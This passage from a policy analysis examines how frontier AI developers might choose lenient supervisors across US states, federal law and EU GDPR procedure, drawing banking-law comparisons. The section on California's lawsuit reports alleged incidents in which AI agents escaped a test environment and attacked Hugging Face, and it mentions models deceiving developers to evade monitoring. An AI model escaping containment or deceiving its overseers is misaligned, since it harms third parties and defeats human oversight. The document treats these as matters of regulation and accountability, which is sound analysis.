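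Location also matters more for a model that the company does not release. Both state laws apply from the start of training and cover risks from internal use, so there is less room to argue, as lawyers are now doing in Brussels, that a model still in research is outside the law. But if a developer trained a model in Texas and only its Texan staff used it, the RAISE Act would not apply to that model, and California would have a much weaker claim to regulate it. A developer that wanted to avoid state supervision of its most dangerous research would therefore gain more from moving that research than its headquarters.

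### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

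Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

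The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Under SB 53, an incident counts as critical if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack, a break-in at another company, does not automatically meet any of these tests.

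The older laws could also cost a developer more than SB 53. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted every misled customer as a violation, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. A court might count far fewer, but SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation is still a poor guide to the penalties California can seek.

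According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas from Bonta's office with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If these allegations are true, even the state where the company is based, which can issue subpoenas, had to go to court to learn what happened in the tests.

OpenAI would not end the case by leaving California now, because an American court generally keeps a case if it had jurisdiction at the start. In Italy, by contrast, OpenAI's Irish establishment ended the case against ChatGPT. If OpenAI moved its testing out of California, the state would find it harder to object to later tests, but it could still sue over misleading statements to Californian customers.

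### States with no special link to OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI before California did. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI and Altman of aggressively marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while hiding serious risks. OpenAI is neither incorporated nor based in Florida, and Uthmeier filed the suit in a local court in Highlands County, a rural area far from any AI lab. His announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, bases the case on harm to Floridians, much as Italy's case against DeepSeek rested on its Italian users.

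After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until the company could show that such tests were safe. Pennsylvania joined the coalition, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The request is not an order, but any of these states can still sue.

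A developer therefore cannot pick one lenient state and rely on it. Even if Delaware or Texas refuses to act against a company, Florida still can. The system is weak at preventing harm, because suits usually follow the harm and few attorneys general have staff who could examine a frontier model beforehand.

### Federal rules as a substitute for state rules

SB 53 does let a developer replace one state duty with a federal one. It works like this:

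1. California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard for reporting incidents has to be at least roughly as strict as California's.
2. The developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. Meeting the federal standard then counts as meeting California's, and breaking it counts as breaking California's law.
4. If the federal standard becomes too weak, the office has to withdraw the designation.

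This clause covers only the reporting of critical incidents. California's law still requires the developer to publish its safety plan and risk assessments. New York has a similar clause but requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports. California does not, so a developer there could report an incident to the federal government without telling the state. Still, California decides which federal standards are good enough, and it can reverse that decision.

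OpenAI had asked for much more in August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. It wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. OpenAI had already agreed to both, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

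Part of this request is reasonable, because California gains little from a second assessment in a different format if a developer has already assessed a model's biological risks for the EU. But the European code and the federal agreements are voluntary. A developer could have left either one, and California would have had to rely on foreign or federal officials to notice broken promises. The final law accepts neither as a general substitute.

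### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. In 2025, Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws with a ten-year ban on enforcing them. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opposed the ban in letters to Congress, arguing that a fast-changing technology needed the flexibility of the states. The Senate rejected the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried another route. In December 2025 he issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court or put pressure on the states in other ways. The California and New York laws could be prime targets, according to the law firm DWT's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier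 AI Developers* (2026).

Several proposals in Congress have since paired pre-emption with federal duties. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, released a broader draft in June 2026. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

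A Senate draft from September goes further than the other proposals in both restricting state laws and regulating developers. It would override state AI laws, but it would also legally require developers to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

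### One national rule or an escape to a lighter supervisor?

Supporters of pre-emption can point to duplication between state laws. From January, a developer will have to report a serious incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, under almost identical definitions. Illinois requires a yearly audit that the other two do not. If ten more states pass their own versions, a developer's safety staff could spend much of their time on paperwork.

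Supporters of federal supervision also argue that it is more democratic. A federal supervisor answers to voters in every state, and so to everyone in the country whom a model might harm. California's rules affect how developers build the models that Ohioans use, but Ohioans cannot vote in California. Europe has the same problem when Ireland leads supervision, because a French user cannot vote for the government that appoints the Irish commissioners. Severe risks also call for knowledge that states lack, such as classified information about biological weapons.

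On the other reading, pre-emption is forum shopping by a whole industry, because Congress can shift authority from the states to the federal government without any developer having to move. American banking set a precedent in 2004, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from many state laws against abusive mortgage lending. The official inquiry into the financial crisis later criticised both that office and the Office of Thrift Supervision for stopping states from curbing abuses.

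Political spending suggests that companies care a great deal about which level of government supervises them. Leading the Future, a group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour a single national framework. That is more than a hundred times the maximum SB 53 penalty, so the group's donors are probably more worried about future state laws than about present ones. Developers disagree, though. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

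Which reading is right depends on what replaces the state laws. The ten-year ban would have replaced them with almost nothing, so it would have been an escape for developers. The September draft would let the federal government block models, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state, so a developer could end up with a stricter supervisor than it has now.

But a power to block models does little if the administration does not want to use it, and after pre-emption nobody else could act. Today, if California loses interest in a developer, Florida or New York can still act. The June draft's three-year limit would reduce the damage from a bad federal rule, although three years is a long time in this industry; three years before the draft, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-4.

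### Testing by invitation

The federal government already examines some models before release, but only with the developer's consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after launch. The institute became CAISI in 2025. Its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, has similar arrangements.

Neither institute can demand a model or stop its release. The developer decides which version to share, how long the testers get, and how much of the model's safeguards they see. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave the British institute access only afterwards, according to TIME magazine. Google had earlier signed international commitments on safety testing, and sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking them.

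Still, voluntary testing can find things a supervisor with legal powers would miss. In 2025 CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could together have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which could have taken OpenAI to court, obtained only changes to help pages and notices for the same product. CAISI's advantage was its technical staff, and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the flaws.

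The arrangement is much weaker when the finding is unwelcome. A developer will readily fix a bug in a day, but following a tester's advice to delay a model for six months could cost it billions of dollars. The developer can ignore that advice and give the tester less time with the next model. An institute that wants to keep its access may therefore soften its conclusions, as a private verifier might to keep a customer.

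SB 53 makes this choice a little more visible. A large developer has to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model's catastrophic risks, so the public can see when none did. The law does not require outside testing, and a developer can still keep the institutes away from a model.

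## Which rules stop firms from choosing a lenient supervisor

A rule can prevent harmful forum shopping by taking away the company's choice of supervisor, removing the differences between supervisors, or keeping one supervisor's inaction from affecting people elsewhere. Several rules already in force in some jurisdictions would stop a developer from escaping a case by opening an office in another country. It is much harder to regulate a powerful model that a company uses only internally and abroad.

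### Power wherever the users are

Under market-based jurisdiction, a developer is subject to the authorities wherever it has users, so it can't choose a lenient supervisor by moving its offices. Italy relied on this to ban DeepSeek, as did Florida to sue OpenAI. The drawbacks are that a developer may face dozens of cases at once and that each authority has to enforce its own decision. Such enforcement has not worked against Clearview AI.

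In the EU, this power also ends when the company opens an office that qualifies it for a lead authority. In its 2019 opinion on changes of establishment, the EDPB treats the lead-authority rule as overriding each country's ordinary power to act for its own residents. If a company instead closes its last EU office during a case, every national authority regains its full powers. A developer that disliked its Irish lead would therefore gain little by leaving the EU and much more by moving to another EU country.

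### Keeping a case where it began

One remedy for such moves is to decide early, and for good, which authority has a case. The Board had four possible cut-offs before it in 2019. In the Italian case against ChatGPT, they would have worked like this:

| Possible cut-off | Date in the Italian case | Who would have had the case |
|---|---|---|
| The authority receives a complaint or starts looking | March 2023 | Italy |
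| It opens an investigation and contacts the company | Spring 2023 | Italy |
| It starts the formal decision-making procedure | 26 January 2024 | Italy |
| It makes a final decision | 2 November 2024 | Ireland |

The Board chose the last cut-off. Ireland became the lead supervisor on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the third cut-off, so even that one would have left the case in Italy.

EU insolvency law already uses an early cut-off. In 2006 the Court of Justice held that a German court kept the case of a trader who had applied for insolvency there and then moved to Spain. The judges wanted to stop debtors from moving to a country with more favourable rules. Debtors could still move before applying, so lawmakers added a safeguard in 2015. The law normally presumes that a company is run from its registered office, but not if the company moved that office to another EU country in the three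 months before the application. A similar rule in data protection would apply to a developer that moved just before an authority opened a case.

An early cut-off has drawbacks. OpenAI would still have faced several national authorities over the launch of ChatGPT, as well as the Irish DPC over everything later. Authorities might also rush to open weak cases just to keep jurisdiction over them. And the company might have no office in the country of the authority that kept the case, which would make the decision harder to enforce, although this matters less if the company wants to keep its users there.

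Testing whether a company's office really makes decisions is supposed to prevent sham moves while avoiding these drawbacks. But nobody applied such a test to OpenAI's Dublin office, and a company can pass one by hiring staff.

### Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act

American banking law limits when a bank can change supervisors by changing its charter. Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, generally bars a bank from switching between state and national charters while it is under a formal enforcement order. The ban also applies if the bank has signed a memorandum of understanding (a less formal agreement to fix problems) about a significant matter.

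An investigation alone does not trigger the ban. The *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012), joint guidance from the federal and state bank supervisors, explains that the old supervisor must warn the new one about any inquiry likely to lead to an order soon and give it access to the files. So a bank that expects an order can still switch, but its new supervisor can see its record. Colonial Bank switched in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to lower its rating, and section 612 would have stopped that only if an order or memorandum was already in place. Guidance from 2009 also covers banks with poor ratings, but it is not a statutory ban.

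A bank under an order can switch only by an exception:

1. The new supervisor sends the old one a plan for fixing the bank's problems.
2. The old supervisor has 30 days to object. If it does, the bank cannot switch.
3. If the switch goes ahead, the new supervisor carries out the plan and keeps the bank's existing ratings and corrective programmes.

Rezende found that banks got better ratings after switching supervisors, so it makes sense to have a bank keep its old ratings when it switches. But this rule helps only until the next examination, when the new supervisor can raise them.

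The agencies expected exceptions to be rare, mostly for banks that had nearly solved their problems or had new owners or managers. In May 2026 the OCC granted one to United Texas Bank in Dallas. The Federal Reserve and the Texas banking department had issued an order against the bank in August 2024 over its controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026) let the bank become a national bank if it accepted a new order with "substantively similar" requirements within three business days of switching. Neither the Federal Reserve nor the Texas banking department objected.

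Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr wrote in *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that section 612 was meant to limit "charter shopping" and that the bank had not made a compelling case. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the OCC to revoke the charter. In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she points out that the OCC's new order appears to drop separate requirements about the bank's governance, including its board members' qualifications.

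Both of the bank's old supervisors could have blocked the switch, and neither did. The OCC also added conditions, such as limits on how many other banks can use United Texas Bank indirectly through its foreign customers. But the old supervisor's veto protects the public only if that supervisor wants to use it, and a supervisor may be glad to hand over a difficult bank.

Section 612 works because a bank needs an official's approval to change its charter, whereas an AI developer can open an office in Dublin without anyone's approval. An EU version would have to let the first authority keep its case or veto the new lead authority's plan for it. Such a rule might have applied to OpenAI, because Italy had issued an order against it in March 2023. But Italy suspended that order within two weeks, and lawyers would have argued about whether a suspended order counts.

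### Shared examinations and binding votes

Other rules let the company choose its supervisor but make the choice matter less. One such rule is to rotate examiners, as American banking does with state and federal examiners. A European equivalent would have the French or German authority examine OpenAI every second time. This would cost more, because each authority would need its own AI specialists and developers would have to explain their systems to several teams.

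From April 2027, new GDPR rules will require the lead authority to answer a request for a joint investigation within a month if the authorities disagree about how to handle a case.

Other authorities have already used binding votes to make Irish fines much larger, but they have to wait for a draft decision before they can object. The new rules partly fix this by letting the Board vote earlier on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint. But an authority will usually have four weeks to comment on the scope, for example to point out that an Irish inquiry into a chatbot's privacy notice leaves out the chatbot's training data. If it misses the deadline, it will generally lose the right to object to the scope later.

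### How Article 66 has worked

The GDPR's emergency procedure, in Article 66, limits how much one authority's inaction affects everyone else. In June 2026, the EDPB's page *Urgent Binding decision of the Board (Art. 66)* listed only two such decisions since the GDPR took effect in 2018.

| | Hamburg, 2021 | Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Facebook's use of WhatsApp users' data | Meta's behavioural advertising |
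| Local ban | 10 May | 14 July |
| Request to the Board | 7 June | 26 September |
| Board's decision | 12 July | 27 October |
| Result | Request refused | Ban across the EEA |

Hamburg acted because WhatsApp was changing its terms and Ireland's DPC had accepted the company's promise that EU users would not be affected, according to Fortune's *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook* (2021). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) found that Hamburg had shown neither a breach nor an urgent need to act. It told the DPC to investigate instead (EDPB, 2021). Hamburg's own ban could last only three months.

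Norway had a much easier case than Hamburg because the DPC had already found that Meta was not complying with its orders, according to Clym's *EDPB Publishes Urgent Binding Decision Banning Meta’s Behavioral Advertising Within the EEA*. Norway asked the Board to enforce its earlier conclusion rather than reach a new one within weeks, as Hamburg had requested.

Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the procedure is better at ending delay in a settled case than at stopping something new. This makes it poorly suited to AI, where urgent cases will often involve a product that no authority has examined before.

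Authorities can do somewhat more with emergency powers than the short list suggests, because they can use them without going to the Board. In January 2021 Italy's Garante ordered TikTok to stop processing the data of users whose age it could not verify. TikTok asked its Italian users to confirm their ages again and removed more than 500,000 accounts. The drawback of such orders is that the same product can be legal in one country and banned in a neighboring one.

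### Deadlines from April 2027

A lead authority can favour a company simply by taking a long time, so the EU has now set deadlines. Regulation 2025/2518 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, and applies from 2 April 2027. The agreed text, the European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), would work like this if a user in Lyon complained about a chatbot on 5 April 2027:

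1. The French CNIL has six weeks, until 17 May, to send the complaint to the authority it thinks is the lead.
2. That authority, say the DPC, has six weeks, until 28 June, to confirm that it leads. If authorities disagree about where the company's main establishment is, the Board decides.
3. The DPC has three months from then to send the others a summary of the main issues.
4. The DPC must produce a draft decision by 28 September 2028, 15 months after confirming its role. In a complex case it can extend this once, by up to a year.

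The draft would therefore arrive within 18 months of the complaint, or 30 months with the longest extension. The DPC took 41 months to send out its draft on the 2018 Facebook complaint, so even a draft with the longest extension would come 11 months sooner.

The second step may also help when it is doubtful that a subsidiary really makes the decisions. The authorities will have to settle at the start which of them leads, and a complaint like noyb's in Austria could prompt one of them to raise that doubt then.

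Missing a deadline has few consequences, however. A late decision is still valid. If the DPC extends a deadline, another authority can tell it that people's rights need protection. If the DPC then misses the extended deadline too, that authority can take emergency measures in its own country without having to prove urgency. As the regulation is worded, this exemption applies only after an extension, not when a lead authority simply misses the first deadline. The complainant could still go to court and cite the delay.

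The 15-month period starts when the lead authority confirms its role after a complaint, so it is unclear how the period applies to inquiries the authority opens itself. The regulation also has no rule for a company that changes its main establishment during a case. If a developer moved from Dublin to Luxembourg after a year, the Luxembourg authority might get a new 15 months.

Deadlines also have a drawback, because an authority that is short of time may settle more complaints, and the regulation makes this easier. The authority can propose to close a complaint about a person's own rights, such as getting a copy of their data, if it has evidence that the breach has ended. The person has four weeks to object, and silence counts as agreement. Other authorities cannot formally object to a case closed this way.

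### A central supervisor outside the Commission

A central supervisor stops firms from choosing their supervisor within its territory, as the ECB did for the euro area's largest banks and the AI Office does for general-purpose models. But if the central supervisor is lenient, no other authority can make up for that. The AI Office is also exposed to political pressure because it is part of the Commission.

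Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, argue that political pressure has already affected enforcement. They write that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally had a fine over Google Search delayed in early 2026. The Commission still fined Google €890 million that July, so the pressure may have changed the timing of enforcement more than the outcome.

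Under one proposal, the EU would create an independent Digital Enforcement Agency by converting an existing agency that runs health and digital spending programmes, as part of its 2028–2034 budget. The new agency would investigate and fine companies under the AI Act and the EU's laws on platforms and digital markets. It would start with 450 to 500 staff supervising 20 to 24 companies. About 140 of the staff would work on general-purpose models and data, compared with just over 40 in the AI Office's safety unit. Joint teams of agency and national officials would supervise each company, and a board of a chair and five full-time members would decide on fines. Fees from the companies would pay for part of the work.

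Under this plan, the Commission would still decide which companies and models the strictest rules cover. Zenner and Koomen argue that foreign governments would stop threatening the EU over fines once no politician could cancel them. That is plausible for a single fine, but a government could still threaten tariffs to keep the Commission from applying the strictest rules to a model, or to get the law changed.

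The agency would take over a cross-border data protection case only if the Commission formally declared that national enforcement had broken down. That is a weak remedy for a lenient lead authority. Zenner and Koomen themselves write that the Commission hesitates to sue member states for fear of upsetting their governments.

An independent agency also faces legal limits. Under the 1958 *Meroni* ruling, EU agencies can exercise only clearly defined powers. A 2014 ruling relaxed this somewhat, and Zenner and Koomen think their agency would not need a treaty change. They expect resistance from the Commission and from national authorities that would lose cases. The think tank CERRE, whose members include companies that the agency would supervise, has a rival plan that could also move enforcement on platforms and AI models out of the Commission. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider by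 August 2029 whether a separate agency is needed, so a decision could be years away.

### Three test cases

The table shows how each rule would treat three developers. The first opens an EU subsidiary during an investigation, as OpenAI did. The second sells in the EU without an establishment there, like DeepSeek. The third uses a powerful model only internally and outside the EU.

| Rule | Subsidiary opened mid-case | No EU establishment | Internal use abroad |
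|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based jurisdiction | Fails where a lead-authority rule overrides it | Works, but fines are hard to collect | Fails: no local users |
| Fixing the case where it opened | Works | Not needed: every authority can already act | Fails: no authority can open a case |
| Test of real decision-making | Stops an empty office, not a staffed one | No effect | Fails: concerns offices, not models |
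| Ban on switching under an order | Works only if the order came first | No effect: there is no switch to block | Fails: no order to start from |
| Emergency powers | Work for three months in one country | Not needed | Fail: no local users to protect |
| Binding votes | Help: the old authority can object to the new lead's draft | Fail: with no lead there is no draft | Fail: no case to vote on |
| Deadlines | Help, but a move may restart the clock | No effect: the new EU rules need a lead authority | Fail: no case to speed up |
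| Joint or rotating examiners | Help: the old authority could stay on the team | Weak: no local office to inspect | Work only if the home supervisor takes part |
| Central supervisor | Works | Works, but fines are hard to collect | Disputed under the AI Act |

The easiest problem to solve is firms changing supervisors in the middle of a case. Lawmakers could solve this by adding an early cut-off for such changes to the GDPR, without creating a new authority.

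Rules are hard to enforce against a developer with no establishment in the EU. A central supervisor could not seize Clearview's assets in New York any more easily than the Dutch authority can. But it can threaten to close the whole EU market at once, which matters a great deal to a developer that earns money there.

Almost no rule works when a developer uses a model internally abroad, because the model has no local users, office or sales to give an authority power over it. The country where the developer does the work has the best claim to supervise it, but the developer can move the work to a country with no law on internal use.

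Banking law offers one way for an outside jurisdiction to address this case. BCCI, a bank incorporated in Luxembourg and run largely from London, collapsed in 1991 after a fraud that no single supervisor could see in full. Later that year, the US Congress passed a law that generally bars a foreign bank from opening an American branch unless a home supervisor oversees its worldwide business. A similar rule for AI would let a developer sell in the EU only if a competent authority somewhere supervised its training and internal use of models. The EU could accept California's supervision if it considered that supervision good enough.

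This condition would work only on developers that want to sell in the EU, and officials could misuse it to keep out foreign competitors. But most frontier developers need the revenue from EU sales, and the condition could apply to products they already sell there, so they could not avoid it by delaying the release of a new model.

### Duplicate cases and conflicting orders

The main objection to many of these rules is that they multiply supervisors. Zenner and Koomen count 315 EU-level bodies with some role in digital rules, and note that TikTok's recommendation system has to satisfy four laws. *AI at risk in the EU* says companies have halted AI projects in Europe because countries interpret the GDPR in contradictory ways. According to the article, Britain's regulator quickly settled that Meta could train AI on public posts, while the EU took months over the same question.

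Grok is an example of duplicated supervision, because X has to answer to both the Commission and the DPC about the chatbot. The Commission ordered X under the Digital Services Act to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026*. The DPC later opened an inquiry into Grok's sexualised images.

Duplicate supervision can be worthwhile if one authority might miss or ignore a problem. As an invented example, suppose each authority has a 30% chance of acting on a real breach. The chance that at least one of five independent authorities acts is then 83%. But adding authorities also makes mistakes more likely. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless product, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 23%. Real authorities copy one another, so both increases would be smaller.

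Overlapping powers are therefore most useful where missing a problem would be far worse than a needless delay. The case for them is much stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for a badly worded privacy notice. Limiting a single authority's order to its own country, as Article 66 does, also reduces the damage from mistakes.

Contradictory orders are rarer than the objection suggests, because a company can usually satisfy two authorities by following the stricter order. A conflict could arise if the DPC told X to delete images that the Commission had told it to keep as evidence. But the GDPR lets a company keep data that another EU law requires it to keep.

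Courts can limit double punishment. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of bpost, a Belgian postal company that two authorities had fined over the same discounts. It held that two cases over the same conduct are acceptable if the law makes them foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the total penalty is proportionate.

Authorities can also coordinate their advice. According to the European Data Protection Board, the Commission and the national data protection authorities published their first joint guidelines in October 2025, on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act, and are working on similar ones for the AI Act. Joint guidelines help companies that want to comply, but they cannot make a slow authority act.

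The comparison with Britain is a fair argument for having one supervisor, but not for letting companies choose it, since British companies do not choose their data protection authority.

### Rules that help or undermine each other

Deadlines and emergency powers work well together, because a deadline without consequences is easy to miss and authorities struggle to prove the urgency that emergency powers require. The new GDPR rules combine them, though only after an extension. Pairing an early cut-off with a test of real decision-making addresses both moves during a case and sham offices opened before one. A central supervisor can keep some local knowledge by using joint teams, as the ECB does.

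The lead-authority rule conflicts with market-based jurisdiction. A company can get a lead authority by opening an office, and it then escapes most market-based jurisdiction. An early cut-off reduces this conflict but does not remove it, because new cases still go to the lead authority.

Binding votes delay cases, even though deadlines are meant to speed them up. Under the new rules, the 15-month clock stops while the Board decides a dispute about scope. After other authorities object to a draft decision, the lead has three months to revise it or send the dispute to the Board, and another three if they object again. A company could benefit from these delays even if it didn't ask for them.

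Tests of where a developer really makes its decisions can also give the host country more reason to be lenient. To pass, a developer has to move senior staff to the country it has chosen, and the more jobs it brings, the more that country would lose if the developer left.
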